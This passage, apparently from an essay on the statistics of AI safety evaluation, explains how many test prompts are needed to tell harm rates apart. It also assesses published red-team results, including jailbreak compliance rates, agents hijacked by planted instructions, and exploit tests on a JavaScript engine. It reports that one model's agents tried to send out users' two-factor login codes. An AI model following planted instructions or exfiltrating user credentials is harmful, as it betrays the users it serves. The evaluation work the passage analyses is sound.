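The number of clean prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Suppose one of two possible rates is half the other. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the lower rate takes 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%. By Kaur's formula, it takes about 4,600 at 0.1% and about 460,000 at 0.001%. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

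These figures are for a single model, and comparing two models is harder. By the sample-size formula above, telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% with 80% power takes about 47,000 separate prompts per model for one comparison, and about 133,000 when correcting for 450 comparisons. A suite with a few hundred or even a few thousand prompts is therefore too small for this comparison even without the correction. All these numbers would be higher if the prompts were clustered.

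Kaur's proposed solution is to use attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose a skilled campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of high-risk models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds shift ninefold toward acceptable risk. It would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much, if the harm rate were 0.1% for high-risk models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. A high attack success rate doesn't mean that an attack discriminates well. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 85% of acceptable ones is far less useful, because five failures shift the odds less than a single failure of the first campaign.

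The success rates in this example are invented. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate them on models already known to be risky or acceptable, and there may be too few such models for the rarest and most severe harms. Kaur concludes that where a harm is too rare for a feasible benchmark, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for a larger benchmark.

### Gaps that survive any correction

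Some published gaps are so large that even a very small suite could establish them. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, while the American models responded to 8%.

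NIST's announcement gives no sample sizes, but twelve independent requests per model would have been enough to separate the models if one had complied with eleven and the other with one. An exact test on separate samples gives p = 0.00011 for that result, just below the threshold for 450 comparisons. Chance is not a serious explanation for this gap, so a critic would need to challenge the choice of requests, the judge or the test conditions.

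The announcement also says that agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A ratio is harder to assess without the underlying rates, because 12% against 1% is much stronger evidence than 1.2% against 0.1% on the same number of tests. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for one such attack on another DeepSeek model, R1. R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, and the American models did so in 4%. With about 50 independent tests per model, that difference would be statistically significant after the correction for 450 comparisons.

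A later CAISI report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), does state the size of one suite. The report compares a Chinese model with American and other Chinese ones, partly on 30 malicious requests about hacking. On a suite of 30, a contrast like 28 compliant responses against 2 has a p-value of about 3 in a trillion. But if one model refuses everything, the other must comply with at least 6 requests (20%) for the difference to be significant in a single exact paired test, and with at least 15 (50%) after correction for 450 comparisons. A suite of this size can distinguish a well-guarded model from one that complies with almost every request, but it can't rank several well-guarded models.

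CAISI conveys some of this uncertainty when it writes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. For hijacking, CAISI used a separate development set to pick the most effective of 31 published attacks for each model, so the selection did not inflate the final scores. For the hacking requests, it also used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, but its description of that test doesn't mention a separate set. If CAISI chose the jailbreaks on the same 30 requests it used for scoring, the reported compliance rates will be somewhat too high, especially for models on which many jailbreaks worked about equally well.

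Large gaps on a few dozen tasks also occur in tests of dangerous capabilities. TechInformed reports on an evaluation in which models tried to exploit vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Chinese model Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running any code it chose, on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models achieved it on an average of 20. When two models differ on 20 tasks, all in the same direction, the exact p-value is about 0.000002. The American models ran without their public versions' safeguards, so the test compares what the models can do, not how likely the public is to get such help from them.

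In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the American models with their providers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without added filters, which is probably how a company hosting them itself would run them. That comparison suits someone choosing between an American provider's service and a Chinese model on their own servers. A researcher asking which developer trains safer models would have to rerun the test without filters on any model. The gap could then be a different size, even though the original gap was far too large to be chance.
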